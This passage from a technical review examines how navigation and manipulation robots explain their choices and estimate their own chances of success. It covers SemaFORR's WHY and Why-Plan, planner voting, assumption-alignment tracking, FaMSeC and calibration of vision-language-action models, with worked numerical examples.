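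The companion would learn more by asking about action 3. Greedy prefers action 4 by 1.92 and Convey prefers action 3 by about 1.8, so the robot would say that it had considered action 3 for the sake of a well-travelled route. This answer would include Convey's objection, which the answer to "why?" left out. The robot would also say, correctly, that it preferred action 4 only slightly. But to ask this question, the companion has to know that action 3 was the close rival. An explainer with all four totals could point this out without being asked.

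WHY can also describe what the robot would do at a hypothetical position. The Advisors score the actions available there, using the robot's current model of the building, and WHY puts the result into the same sentence with "I would" in place of "I decided to". Like Debrief, it reruns the decision procedure, and the answer is as reliable as the robot's model of that position.

### How sure are you?

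When a rule made the decision, the robot answers that it is highly confident. For the rest, WHY combines two measures.

The level of agreement, *G*, starts from the share of the maximum possible score that the chosen action received. Call this share *p*. Four Advisors could have given action 4 up to 40 points and gave it 22, so *p* is 0.55. Then

*G* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.50.

Statisticians know this formula as Gini impurity. It is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when *p* is one half. Korpan and colleagues read a low value as agreement and a high value as conflict.

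Overall support, *T*, compares the winning total with the totals of all the actions. The four totals average 16.75 and have a standard deviation of 7.93, so *T* is (22 − 16.75) / 7.93, or 0.66. Confidence, *L*, is the product

*L* = (0.5 − *G*) × *T*,

which comes to about 0.003 for action 4. Each measure has three bands, and each band has a phrase. The table also shows how often the measures fell into each band in the simulation described below.

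| Measure | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement *G* | Above 0.45: "My reasons conflict" (67% of decisions) | 0.25 to 0.45: "I've only got a few reasons" (30%) | Up to 0.25: "I've got many reasons" (2%) |
| Support *T* | Up to 0.75: "don't really want" (2%) | 0.75 to 1.5: "somewhat want" (60%) | Above 1.5: "really want" (38%) |
| Confidence *L* | Up to 0.0375: "not" sure (55%) | 0.0375 to 0.375: "only somewhat" sure (43%) | Above 0.375: "really" sure (2%) |

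All three measures are low for action 4, so the robot reports them together. It says, "I'm not sure about my decision because my reasons conflict," and adds that it doesn't really want this more than anything else. This is a fair answer for a choice that won by one point in 40, and it tells the companion something the first two answers don't.

*G* is flawed because it depends only on the total of the Advisors' scores and so can't distinguish agreement from disagreement. If two Advisors give an action 10 and two give it 0, *p* is one half and *G* is 0.5, as it should be. If all four give it 5, *G* is again 0.5, and the robot would report that its reasons conflict even though its Advisors all gave the action the same lukewarm score.

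Unanimous dislike has the opposite effect. Suppose all four Advisors give the winning action 1 point out of 10, and the other three actions get a total of 1 point each. The winner's share is 0.1, so *G* is 0.18, in the band for "many reasons". *T* is 1.5 and *L* is 0.48, in the band for "really". WHY's template then produces an explanation that the robot is really sure because it has many reasons for its decision. A companion would want a warning instead, because the robot has almost no reasons and chose the least bad of four bad moves.

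*Planning and Explanations with a Learned Spatial Model* (Epstein and Korpan, 2019) describes *G* more carefully. It says that a low value means agreement "in support or opposition", and that a value near 0.5 can also mean that no Advisor has a strong opinion. But it keeps the same formula and phrases, so the robot's sentences still don't make the distinction. A simple remedy would be to measure the spread of the Advisors' scores for the chosen action separately from their average.

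A subtler limit of *T* is that it compares the winner with the average option instead of the runner-up. If two actions total 22 and 21 and eight others total 5 each, *T* is almost 2, mostly because of the eight poor options. That puts the winner in the band for "really want", even though the best two are only one point apart.

Even with better formulas, *L* would measure how the Advisors voted, whereas Korpan and colleagues describe confidence as the robot's trust that its decision will help it reach the target. They don't check whether the robot reached the target more often, or faster, after decisions it was "really sure" about. Eleven Advisors can agree and all be wrong, for instance because the learned model shows an opening where there is none. So the robot's answer to "how sure are you?" has no established calibration, and a companion should treat it as a report on the balance of reasons.

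### What the simulation measured

Korpan and colleagues ran WHY in a simulation of Freight, a wheeled robot, on a 60-by-90-metre office floor modelled on a building at Hunter College in New York. The robot travelled to 230 destinations and made 107,902 decisions, 22,982 of them by rule and 84,920 by total score. WHY took 2.5 milliseconds per explanation on average, so it could explain a decision at any point in the journey without delaying the robot.

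It produced 156,028 different answers. Nearly 32,000 answered "why?", about 124,000 answered "why not something else?", and 13 answered "how sure are you?". This variety comes largely from combining a few phrases and reasons in many ways, so it doesn't show that the answers were apt. Korpan and colleagues also scored the wording with the Coleman-Liau index, which estimates a US school grade from the length of words and sentences. The average was 6.2, about sixth grade, and the answers about confidence were the hardest at 8.2. The index doesn't measure whether a listener would understand what "my reasons conflict" implies about how the robot will move over the next few metres.

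The paper reports no human subjects, and the bands used to turn numbers into phrases have no outside support. Korpan and colleagues inspected thousands of decisions and divided the values where it seemed appropriate, and they call the result ad hoc. A small shift in a cutoff can change what the robot says. If the filter had been 0.70 instead of 0.75, ElbowRoom's reason would have appeared in the worked example.

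In the simulation, the winning action received between about 34% and 66% of the available points in two thirds of the heuristic decisions, so few choices had overwhelming support. The robot would have said it was "not sure" more than half the time. The simulation couldn't test whether people would find these admissions of uncertainty useful or tiresome.

Korpan and colleagues suggest that SemaFORR could also run alongside any other navigation program and learn its model in parallel. If the other program chose a different action from SemaFORR, WHY could still explain that action by citing whichever Advisors supported it. This use needs more caution, because the explanation might sound just as natural even though those Advisors had no part in the decision. It would be a post hoc rationalisation, whereas the same templates give a partly faithful account when SemaFORR is in charge.

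### From single moves to whole plans

Explaining a single move is less useful when the robot follows a plan. Epstein and Korpan describe a later version of SemaFORR that has planners and an extra rule, Enforcer, which sends the robot to the next waypoint on its route as soon as that waypoint is in view. In this version, rules made about 64% of the decisions, up from 21% in the earlier trials. The robot's usual answer to "why did you do that?" became that it could see the next waypoint and was moving closer to it. This is true, but the person probably wants to know why the waypoint is there.

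*Toward Natural Explanations for a Robot's Navigation Plans* (Korpan and Epstein, 2018) introduced Why-Plan, which answers the question "Why does your plan go this way?" It assumes that the person asking has a different objective in mind from the robot's. In the paper's example, the robot plans its route to avoid crowds, while the person has the shortest path in mind. Why-Plan computes the best route for each objective, then measures both routes by both objectives.

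Write *H* for the person's objective and *R* for the robot's, each as a cost to keep low. Why-Plan takes two differences:

*D*<sub>H</sub> = *H*(robot's route) − *H*(person's route)

*D*<sub>R</sub> = *R*(robot's route) − *R*(person's route)

The first can't be negative, because no route is shorter than the shortest one, and the second can't be positive, because no route does better than the robot's on the robot's own objective. If both are zero, the robot says that the two routes are equally good. If only *D*<sub>H</sub> is zero, it mentions only its own route's advantage. Otherwise it admits that its route is longer and then states the advantage, in the form "although..., I think mine is...".

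In the example *D*<sub>H</sub> is 9.6, which falls in the middle band and becomes "somewhat shorter". *D*<sub>R</sub> is −6,729, far into the strongest band, and becomes "a lot less crowded". The robot admits that there may be "a somewhat shorter way" and says that its own is a lot less crowded. (The paper's printed list of phrases seems to have the bands in reverse, with "a bit" for the largest differences, so a reader who applied it literally would get the opposite wording.)

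This sentence is more dependable than WHY's account of a single move because the robot names the one objective that produced its route. The size of the difference is less exact, since the planner's cost combines distance with crowding and the sentence attributes all of it to crowds. Why-Plan also computes the shorter route for the comparison. The planner searched for the lowest-cost route by its own measure and never compared the two finished routes. The wording "there may be" fits this, since the robot doesn't claim to have considered and rejected the other route.

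The usefulness of an explanation depends largely on guessing the person's objective. Someone pushing a trolley may prefer the shorter route, but someone on crutches may be asking about the ramp, and a sentence about crowds wouldn't answer their question. Korpan and Epstein assume that the person and the robot know the same relevant facts, but acknowledge that the question might arise because the person knows that a corridor is closed, or doesn't know that one is crowded. They leave it to a broader system to find the source of the mismatch.

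The researchers tested Why-Plan in simulation with 40 destinations. It produced 3,327 explanations, taking an average of 4.9 milliseconds each. The researchers inspected the explanations themselves and found them intelligible.

Epstein and Korpan extended the method to more questions, including "What makes your plan better than mine?" and "How sure are you about your plan?" The robot's answer about confidence depends on how much better its route is by its own objective and how much worse it is by the person's. A robot that prefers hallways might be "really sure" because its route follows them a lot better and is only somewhat longer. As with single moves, this confidence reflects the trade-off between objectives and doesn't include the chance of reaching the target. In separate navigation trials, the same controller reached 93.9% of its targets, so some plans that looked good by every measure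 presumably failed.

They tested the explanations on 80 targets on a larger simulated floor. Answers about plans took 5.6 milliseconds on average and scored 6.5 for readability. The 9,796 answers used only 22 different wordings, six of which answered "why does your plan go this way?". There were so few because the method compares one pair of objectives and has three bands for each difference. Epstein and Korpan, too, leave tests with people to future work.

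### When plans compete in a vote

A robot with several planners has to choose among their routes. Epstein and Korpan's version of SemaFORR has three planners, which favour open regions, hallways and conveyors. Each starts from ordinary distances and adjusts them to fit its preference. The region planner, for instance, counts a step inside a known region at a quarter of its length and a step outside all regions at ten times its length. Each planner proposes its best route, then measures the other planners' routes using its own adjusted distances. SemaFORR converts the results to a common scale from 0 to 10, adds them up for each route and takes the route with the lowest total.

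This gives the robot a new reason for its choice, which the explanation leaves out. In one illustration, the region planner's route wins the vote because it is also fairly short and passes through a hallway, which makes it acceptable to the other planners. But the template for explaining plans compares only the winning planner's objective with the one attributed to the person. The robot would say that its way is better at using open regions, which is true of the region planner's route whether or not it wins the vote.

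Every planner's route is the best one by that planner's own measure, so the robot could praise any of them on that basis. If the hallway route had won, the robot could have praised it for following hallways. That would correctly describe the route but wouldn't explain why the robot chose it over the other two. To explain the choice, the robot would have to report the vote, for example by saying that its route came second on hallways and on conveyors and that no other route did as well overall. The published test avoided this problem by fixing the hallway planner as the robot's planner and a shortest-path planner as the person's.

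In 2021 Korpan and Epstein turned voting into a general method for planning with several objectives, designed to produce contrastive explanations. That year Korpan (2021), in *Metareasoning, Opportunistic Exploration, and Explanations for Autonomous Indoor Navigation*, also combined explanations of behaviour, confidence and intentions with metareasoning that intervenes when the robot fails to make progress, again evaluated in simulation. The evidence for voting as a way to explain choices is narrow. Korpan (2023), in *VBMO*, notes that the 2021 evaluation of the voting method used a single environment and eight objectives, six of them based on the same learned model, so the objectives were highly correlated. With such objectives, the robot would seldom face a hard choice that needed explaining.

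The 2023 paper also compares three ways of counting the votes. Range voting adds up the costs, as SemaFORR does. Borda voting has each objective rank the plans and awards points for the ranks. Combined approval voting gives a plan +1 for each objective on which its cost is the lowest possible and −1 for each on which it is the highest, and ignores everything in between. Korpan applies all three to the same table of costs for six plans and six objectives. These are the results for the three leading plans:

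| Plan | Range (lowest wins) | Borda (highest wins) | Approval (highest wins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 1.9 | 26 | **2** |
| Plan 2 | **1.8** | 27 | 0 |
| Plan 3 | 1.9 | **28** | 1 |

Each of these voting rules picks a different winner from the same costs. A robot that explains its route as the best across all its objectives therefore leaves out the voting rule, which helped decide the choice. The explanation should include the objectives, the costs and, at least when another rule would have changed the result, the voting rule.

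Plan 2's win under range voting also shows the difficulty that ElbowRoom caused in the worked example. Compared with plan 1, it is better by 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 on four objectives, worse by 0.1 on another, and worse by 1.0 on the fifth objective, where it has the highest possible cost. It wins by 0.1 in total. An explainer that mentioned only large differences would report the plan's one serious disadvantage and none of the four advantages that made it win.

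Korpan proves that range voting never selects a plan when another candidate is at least as good on every objective and better on one. The robot can therefore always name an objective on which its plan beats any other candidate a person points to, unless the two are equal on every objective. Korpan's larger tests assessed the quality of the plans on 156 maps from a video game. Range voting took 0.18 seconds on average, compared with 0.72 for a planner that searched using an equally weighted sum of the objectives, and its plans had lower combined costs. When the three objectives were distance, number of steps and a random cost, range voting chose the shortest-distance plan 77% of the time, and the other two voting methods chose it about 89% of the time.

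## Explaining a choice by the robot's estimate of its own success

SemaFORR can tell a companion which route it prefers and by how much, but its answers leave open whether the route will get them there. To answer that, a robot needs an estimate of its own chance of success. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, describe three kinds of explanation, only one of which contains such an estimate:

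- A policy explanation answers "why this plan?" or "why not that one?" It shows that the plan is the only one the robot's decision method could produce, or the best one by some criterion such as cost.
- A failure explanation answers questions such as "the robot is at the table, so why didn't it pick up my drink?" It names the cause of the error that stopped the robot.
- An alignment explanation answers "will this plan succeed?" It reports how well the decision method fits the situation and how likely the robot is to complete its task.

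A policy explanation can be correct even when the robot is bound to fail, because the explanation takes the decision method's assumptions for granted. Suppose a planner assumes that the gripper can pick up every block on a table, and it finds a six-move plan, the shortest possible. One block lies flat against a wall, where the gripper can't close around it. If someone asks why the robot chose this plan, "because no shorter plan exists" is a correct answer, but the robot will still get stuck at that block. Rechecking the planner's work won't reveal the problem, because the reasoning contains no mistake.

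The robot can give an alignment explanation at any time, even before it reaches the block. After a failure, it can look up which assumptions had just stopped being true, so Cao and colleagues regard the alignment explanation as including the failure explanation.

A robot's estimate of its own success explains a choice only if the robot used the estimate to choose. A robot that hands a jar to a person because its estimated chance of success fell below 50% can truthfully give that estimate as the reason. If it calculates the estimate only when someone asks, the estimate describes its chance of success but played no part in the decision.

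### Checking what the decision method takes for granted

Assumption-alignment tracking, the method behind these explanations, has four steps:

1. The designers list what the decision method takes for granted, for instance that the blocks are within reach.
2. For each assumption they write an assumption checker, a small program that uses the robot's sensor data to test whether the assumption still holds. A checker returns either true or false, or a score for how well the assumption holds.
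3. The robot attempts the task many times while the designers record the checkers' outputs and the result of each trial. From these records, a learning algorithm builds a predictor that turns any set of outputs into a probability of success.
4. To answer a "what if?" question, the robot flips the output of one or more checkers and runs the predictor again. This gives a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have been different had some condition been different.

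One simple predictor finds the past records that most resemble the current one. If the robot went on to succeed in eight of the ten closest cases, the estimate is 0.8. Cao and colleagues point out that the explanation could then include those cases.

Assumption-alignment tracking gives a robot material for judging its own reasoning, even though its checkers look at the world. When a checker finds that the gripper can't hold a block, the robot learns something about the block. If its planner relies on being able to hold that block, the robot can also conclude that it shouldn't trust the plan. That conclusion is about the robot's own reasoning, so it answers the possible objection, similar to the one Davis raised about the robot and the cupboard, that this is ordinary belief updating.

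Cao and colleagues tried the method on a simulated robot that arranges nine blocks at the centre of a table. At each step the robot can bring in outlying blocks, turn over blocks that are upside down, separate blocks that touch, or put blocks in their final positions. They ran 66 trials with different starting layouts. The predictor was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on 47 of the trials and tested it on the other 19, 12 of which had succeeded and 7 failed.

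In one trial, around the sixth time step, the robot reports that five assumptions are violated, that its probability of success is about 0.05 and that it is therefore likely to fail. It adds that the probability would have been 0.75 if the status of "setup_grippable" had been different. This is presumably the assumption that the robot can grip the blocks it has to position. By about step 11, that assumption holds and the estimate has risen to about 0.75. The robot now reports that it is likely to succeed and that the probability would be 0.90 if "scatter_reachable" also held.

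The counterfactual is more useful here than the list of violations because it identifies the assumption with the largest effect on the estimate. At step 11, the robot expected to succeed even though at least one assumption was still false. Failure explanations therefore also call for caution, because the assumptions that were false just before a failure are only possible causes, and some may have been harmless.

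The published example contains a mistake. The robot's message at step 11 still lists "setup_grippable" as violated, although the paper's text attributes the improvement to its being satisfied. A user who acted on the message would look for a problem that no longer existed.

In its counterfactual at step 6, the robot gave a figure of 0.75, and its estimate later reached 0.75. This match doesn't confirm the counterfactual, because both figures come from the same predictor. If "setup_grippable" was the only input that changed, the predictor had to return the same number, whatever the robot's real chances were.

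Cao and colleagues judged the explanations themselves. They acknowledge that they understood names such as "hasPossession" because they had designed the checkers, and that a study with users would need to replace these names with plain sentences.

### Measuring whether the estimates are any good

Cao and colleagues give the predictor two marks, an AUC of 0.916 and an expected calibration error of 8.6%.

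AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a predictor ranks trials. It is the probability that the predictor gave a randomly chosen successful trial a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities of success and how often success follows. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write perfect calibration as

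P(*Y* = 1 | *C* = *c*) = *c*,

where *C* is the robot's stated confidence and *Y* is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Of all the trials for which the robot says 80%, it should complete 80%. To measure the error, researchers sort the trials by confidence, divide them into bins and find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin. Expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of trials in each bin.

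Suppose a robot makes ten attempts. It estimates a 0.8 chance of success for five of them and succeeds in four. It estimates 0.4 for the other five and succeeds in one. The gap between the estimate and the success rate is 0 in the first bin and 0.2 in the second, so the calibration error, which is the average gap, is 0.10. For the AUC, the five successes and five failures form 25 pairs. The success has the higher estimate in 16 pairs, the two tie in 8, and the failure has the higher estimate in 1. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (16 + 4) / 25, or 0.80.

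The table compares these estimates with two other sets for the same ten attempts. It also includes the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome. A lower score is better.

| Estimates | AUC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.80 | 10% | 0.18 |
| Halved to 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.24 |
| 0.5 every time | 0.50 | 0% | 0.25 |

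If the robot halved every estimate, it would still rank its attempts in the same order but would be far too pessimistic about the better ones. An estimate of 0.5 every time would be perfectly calibrated, because half the attempts succeed, but it wouldn't help anyone decide when to step in. The Brier score penalises both faults.

The block robot's AUC is good for such a small test. The 12 successes and 7 failures form 84 pairs, so if each trial contributed one estimate, the predictor ranked about 77 of the pairs correctly. The calibration error is harder to interpret. A predictor that always output 66%, the success rate in the training trials, would have had a calibration error of about 3% on the test trials, where 63% succeeded. That is lower than the 8.6% Cao and colleagues report. With only 19 trials, the bins are also very small. If a bin holds four trials, its success rate can only be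 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated estimate of 60% would show a gap of at least 10 points.

### What flipping a checker can show

Cao and colleagues compare their counterfactuals to Debrief's replays of a simulated pilot's decisions. Both methods change inputs in a similar way, but Debrief changes the inputs to the program that made the decision, so the result is a fact about that program. Flipping a checker changes the input to a predictor of success, so it shows what the predictor would output, and the actual outcome might be different.

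Suppose a robot fetches jars from a storeroom, and in poor light it can neither read the labels nor see the jars well enough to grasp them. The predictor learns that the robot tends to fail when labels are unreadable. Flipping the "label is readable" checker to true raises the estimate, so the robot says that it would probably have succeeded if the label had been readable. But a larger label wouldn't help, because the robot still couldn't see the jar well enough to grasp it. If no training trial had a readable label in poor light, the predictor's estimate for that combination is also a guess.

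Cao and colleagues note that SHAP, a common method for dividing a prediction among its inputs, requires checkers that are independent of one another, while flipping does not. This is true of the calculation, but a listener who hears "I would have succeeded if..." will take it as advice about what to change, and then it matters whether the checkers depend on one another. It would be safer for the robot to say "I usually succeed when the label is readable" until someone has tried changing the label.

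Assumption checkers also detect only the problems that designers thought to check for. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* that a sophisticated decision method may rely on a very large number of assumptions, that nobody can know in advance which will matter, and that checking them all could take more computation than making the decision. They add that a violated assumption may change the odds of success without determining the outcome. The learned predictor largely meets this last objection because it turns violations into a probability, but it cannot account for an assumption that is missing from the list.

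### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

Israelsen and colleagues propose a complementary approach called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), which they describe as a form of meta-reasoning. The robot analyses its own decision process and compares the results with standards that a person sets, instead of checking assumptions one by one. Their running example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts through a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. A supervisor who doesn't know how the truck plans its route decides whether to approve each delivery.

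FaMSeC divides self-confidence into five factors:

| Factor | Question | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Did the system turn the user's wishes into the right objective? | Falls if the system may have misread the supervisor's new instructions |
| Model and data validity | Does the system's model match what happens? | Rises with a finer model of movement in space and time |
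| Solver quality | Is the planning method good enough for this task? | Rises if the planner simulates more possible futures |
| Outcome assessment | Are the likely results good enough? | Falls if the truck has to make a detour or meet a tighter deadline |
| Past experience | How did this task and similar ones go before? | Falls after failures on the same roads |

Israelsen and colleagues compute only outcome assessment and solver quality. They suggest ways to compute the other three, but consider those harder because they concern how people turned a real task into a model.

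A robot can, however, base its estimate on a simple measure of past experience. *Can you do this?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that updates its estimate after each task and reports it in conversation. When asked after a dance how likely it is to be able to dance, the robot answers 0.91667. A record of 11 successes in 12 attempts would produce this number, and if that is its source, the five decimal places suggest far more precision than 12 attempts can support.

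### Outcome assessment

The truck assesses likely outcomes by simulating its plan many times and scoring each run. It gains 1,000 points for reaching the destination, loses 100 for each time step on the way and loses 1,000 if the gang catches it. Israelsen and colleagues chose these values for illustration. They set the minimum acceptable score at zero, which the truck meets if it arrives within ten steps without being caught.

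Let *z* be the score of a run and *z*\* the minimum acceptable score. Two averages summarise the simulations:

*U* = the average of (*z* − *z*\*), counting runs below the minimum as 0

*L* = the average of (*z*\* − *z*), counting runs above the minimum as 0

*U* is the average surplus and *L* the average shortfall. With the paper's basic setting, the outcome score is

*I*<sub>O</sub> = (*U* − *L*) / (*U* + *L*).

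It ranges from −1, when every run falls short, to 1, when every run exceeds the minimum.

Suppose the truck has a 70% chance of arriving after four steps, for 600 points, and a 30% chance of being caught after three, for −1,300. Then *U* is 0.7 × 600 = 420, *L* is 0.3 × 1,300 = 390, and *I*<sub>O</sub> is 30/810, or about 0.04. The truck will probably deliver the doughnuts, but its confidence is close to neutral because a capture loses more than twice as many points as a delivery earns.

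The score is therefore a poor substitute for a probability of success, and it depends heavily on the values assigned to the outcomes. If the penalty for capture were 2,000, *I*<sub>O</sub> would fall to −0.24 for the same plan with the same odds. The supervisor would learn much more from "I have a 70% chance of arriving, but the penalty for being caught is more than twice the reward for arriving" than from "my confidence is 0.04".

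Israelsen and colleagues introduced this measure partly because a planner's usual objective, the average total reward, doesn't show how widely outcomes vary. *U* − *L* equals the average score minus the minimum standard, and *U* + *L* is the average distance between the scores and that standard. The sign of *I*<sub>O</sub> therefore still depends only on whether the average score meets the standard, and the spread of outcomes affects only its size. They acknowledge that a moderately positive value can mean likely small gains with a possible large loss, or likely small losses with a possible large gain.

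They also simulated 10,000 runs on one road network using the best possible plan for the truck's model. The truck arrived slightly less often than the gang caught it, and *I*<sub>O</sub> was below zero. Here the truck could correctly give both a policy explanation, that no plan was better, and a self-assessment, that it expected to fall short. The supervisor would learn that the problem lay in the roads and the starting positions, and that more planning wouldn't help.

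### Solver quality

Finding the best possible plan usually takes too long on a large map, so the truck uses a faster method called Monte Carlo tree search. This method simulates many sequences of moves up to a fixed depth and picks the action that did best. Solver quality measures how much performance the truck loses by planning this way.

Israelsen and colleagues compare the truck's planner with a "trusted" one that uses more computation. The truck can't run the trusted planner on every new map, so they run it in advance on practice maps and train a model to predict the mean and spread of its scores on other maps. The truck then simulates its own plan and compares the resulting scores with the prediction.

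The comparison uses the Hellinger distance *H*, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If both sets of scores roughly follow bell curves, with means *μ*<sub>C</sub> for the truck's planner and *μ*<sub>T</sub> for the trusted one, and standard deviations *σ*<sub>C</sub> and *σ*<sub>T</sub>, then

*H*² = 1 − √[2*σ*<sub>C</sub>*σ*<sub>T</sub> / (*σ*<sub>C</sub>² + *σ*<sub>T</sub>²)] × exp[−(*μ*<sub>C</sub> − *μ*<sub>T</sub>)² / 4(*σ*<sub>C</sub>² + *σ*<sub>T</sub>²)].

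A distance doesn't indicate which planner is better, or whether the difference is large by the standards of the task. The next step adds both:

*M* = ±√*f* × *H*, where *f* = |*μ*<sub>C</sub> − *μ*<sub>T</sub>| / (highest score − lowest score in the practice data).

The sign is positive if the truck's planner has the higher mean. The last step puts the result on a scale from 0 to 2:

*I*<sub>S</sub> = 2 / (1 + e<sup>−5*M*</sup>).

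A value of 1 means that the planners are equally good, and a value near 0 means that the truck's planner is much worse. (The printed formulas subtract the means in the opposite order and divide *M* by 5, but the paper's own description and results fit only the version given here.)

Suppose the truck's planner averages −200 points and the trusted planner averages 200, both with a standard deviation of 400, and the practice scores span 4,000 points. Then *H* is 0.34, *f* is 0.1, *M* is −0.11 and *I*<sub>S</sub> is about 0.74. The truck could report that its planner is somewhat weaker than the trusted planner.

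This score depends on the practice range as well as on the planners. In an artificial example from the paper, a planner scores 0.667 when the range is 5 and 0.002 when the range is 0.05, with nothing else changed. The bell curves also fit the truck's scores only roughly, because those scores form two clusters, one for deliveries and one for captures. Israelsen and colleagues concede that the bell-curve assumption is sometimes hard to justify.

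They tested the measure on two road networks. On the smaller one, with 13 intersections, planners that looked six to ten moves ahead did about as well as the trusted planner, which looked nine ahead. Planners that looked one to three moves ahead did much worse. On the larger network, with 45 intersections, the trusted planner looked 25 moves ahead, and only planners that looked 22 or 28 ahead came close to it. A search depth that was ample for the small network was therefore far too shallow for the large one, and a supervisor could not learn this from watching the truck succeed on the small network.

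Oddly, on the large map, the planner that looked only one move ahead scored 0.83, higher than those that looked 4 to 19 moves ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the deeper planners could detect the danger but not find a way past it, so they waited and lost points for doing so.

They simulated the trusted planner directly in these two tests, but in others they used the predictive model, which they had trained on 341 randomly generated road networks. With a planner that looked three moves ahead, solver quality was slightly above 1 when the truck moved as intended only 25% of the time, and slightly below 1 when it did so 75% of the time. Looking further ahead probably helps less when the truck rarely moves as intended.

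### Combining the two scores

Solver quality fits the definition of metareasoning more clearly than outcome assessment does, because it measures how good the planning itself is, while the outcome score comes from the planner's own model.

The two scores are most informative together. In one simulation, Israelsen and colleagues stopped the planner before it had finished improving its plan. Every run scored below zero, so the outcome score, *I*<sub>O</sub>, was −1, even though a finished plan did well on the same map. A supervisor who saw only this score might conclude that the delivery was too dangerous. If the solver score was also low, the truck could say, "I expect to fail, but mainly because I haven't planned well enough." The supervisor could then give the truck more time to plan instead of cancelling the delivery. This may be one reason why, in a separate study, supervisors who received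 both scores managed deliveries better than those in other groups.

Israelsen and colleagues say that FaMSeC assesses whether the decision process is adequate for the task and does not try to explain individual actions, such as why the truck turned left at a particular junction. It also requires a model that can simulate whole tasks and a person who can set sensible standards, and it assumes that the robot's perception is accurate.

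FaMSeC's most serious weakness is that its simulations come from the robot's own model. Suppose high fuel prices lead the gang to stop chasing the truck and wait in ambush where escape is difficult. If the model doesn't include ambushes, the simulated deliveries will still go well and both scores will stay high. Designers don't have to list their assumptions for FaMSeC, but they need the same foresight to build its model. Israelsen and colleagues accept that a system can detect only what its designers built it to look for, and they recommend comparing predictions with real results, for instance with the Brier score.

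A robot can catch some of these errors during the task. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) use a quick statistical test to compare a robot's observations with its model's predictions. When the two differ enough, the robot reassesses its chances. A truck that met an ambush could revise its estimate before the next delivery, or perhaps before finishing the current one. Conlon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated delivery task. *Model Proficiency in Centralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) extends proficiency assessment from a single system to a centrally controlled team and leaves distributed teams to future work.

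### Robots without an explicit planner

Recent work deals with robots that have no list of assumptions or planner to inspect. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into motor commands. Zollo and Zemel studied whether such a model's confidence matches its success rate.

Many of these models choose each part of a movement, such as the position of the gripper, from a fixed set of values and assign a probability to each value. Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the chosen values to get the model's confidence. If a model gives 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55 to three parts of its first movement, its confidence is 0.80. This confidence applies to the next movement, so it may not match the chance of completing the task. SemaFORR's confidence has a similar limitation.

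Zollo and Zemel propose two corrections. The first is to ask for confidence under several wordings of the same instruction, such as "pick up the coffee cup" and "grab the mug", and average the answers. The second adapts Platt scaling. It replaces a confidence *c* with 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*αc* + *β*)</sup>), with *α* and *β* fitted to trials with known results. They fit a separate pair for each part of the movement, because confidence was too high for some parts and too low for others. In tests with four models, averaging over wordings consistently reduced calibration error. All the tests were in simulation, and they say that much more work is needed before anyone applies the findings to real robots.

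Neither correction changes what the robot does. The robot acts on the original instruction and discards the movements it would have made under the other wordings. The corrected estimate may predict success better, but it is less directly connected to the computation that chose the movement.

Other vision-language-action models produce continuous movements and provide no such probabilities. In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimate success by using the model's internal features to measure how familiar the situation is. They pair each moment of each successful demonstration with a random list of +1s and −1s, then train a small network to predict the list from the features. Because the lists are random, the network learns to output the average of the lists for moments that look alike. The average of *n* coin flips has an expected square of 1/*n*, so the mean square of the output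 is about 0.25 for a situation that resembles four demonstrated moments and about 0.01 for one that resembles a hundred. The network also accounts for how far the task has progressed, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after lifting. Huang and colleagues then convert the scores into probabilities by using Platt scaling on successful and failed attempts.

This assumes that familiar situations are more likely to end in success. That is reasonable for a robot that learned by imitating successful demonstrations, but an unfamiliar situation can also be harmless. On a simulated benchmark, the robot succeeded more often when it handed control to an expert as its confidence fell than when no expert intervened. Expert help at random moments would probably also raise the success rate, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the robot asked at the right times.

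A robot that hands over control in this way can faithfully explain the handover by saying that its estimate of success had fallen, because that fall triggered the handover. But it can't say what caused the fall. A low familiarity score could reflect the lighting, the object or the position of the arm, whereas an assumption checker has a name that a designer can turn into an explanation.

A written self-description is easier to read. In *iAm.md*, Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues (2026) give a language-model agent a document that lists the robot's joints, sensors and software functions. Anything the available evidence can't establish is marked "unknown". Before acting, the agent checks whether the document and the robot's running software support the request. If they don't, it records the task as blocked.

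In a test on a simulated robot, the agent had to write a program to pick up a drink can and place it on a sofa. With the document, it produced a working program in 50.4 minutes, and 4 of its 10 grasp attempts succeeded. Without the document, it failed all 19 grasp attempts before reaching the 110-minute limit. This single comparison on one robot measured how quickly the agent wrote a program, not whether it correctly judged which tasks it could do.

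The entries marked "unknown" are still useful for explanations. According to the document, a successful gripper command shows only that the fingers reached their intended positions. The document lists whether the robot keeps hold of an object as unknown because no sensor can detect it. If the can went missing on the way to the sofa, a robot with this record could answer, "My gripper closed as planned, but I can't tell whether I was still holding the can."

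## Explaining why the robot stopped planning, changed method or changed goal

A robot's plan alone can't explain some of its behaviour, such as standing still in an empty corridor, backing away from a clear path or abandoning a half-finished job. The reason can be a decision about how to decide, for instance that more planning is worth the wait or that the current planner isn't working. The systems below make such decisions, and most keep some information that could explain them, but none of the published accounts reports giving that explanation to a person.

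### When to stop planning

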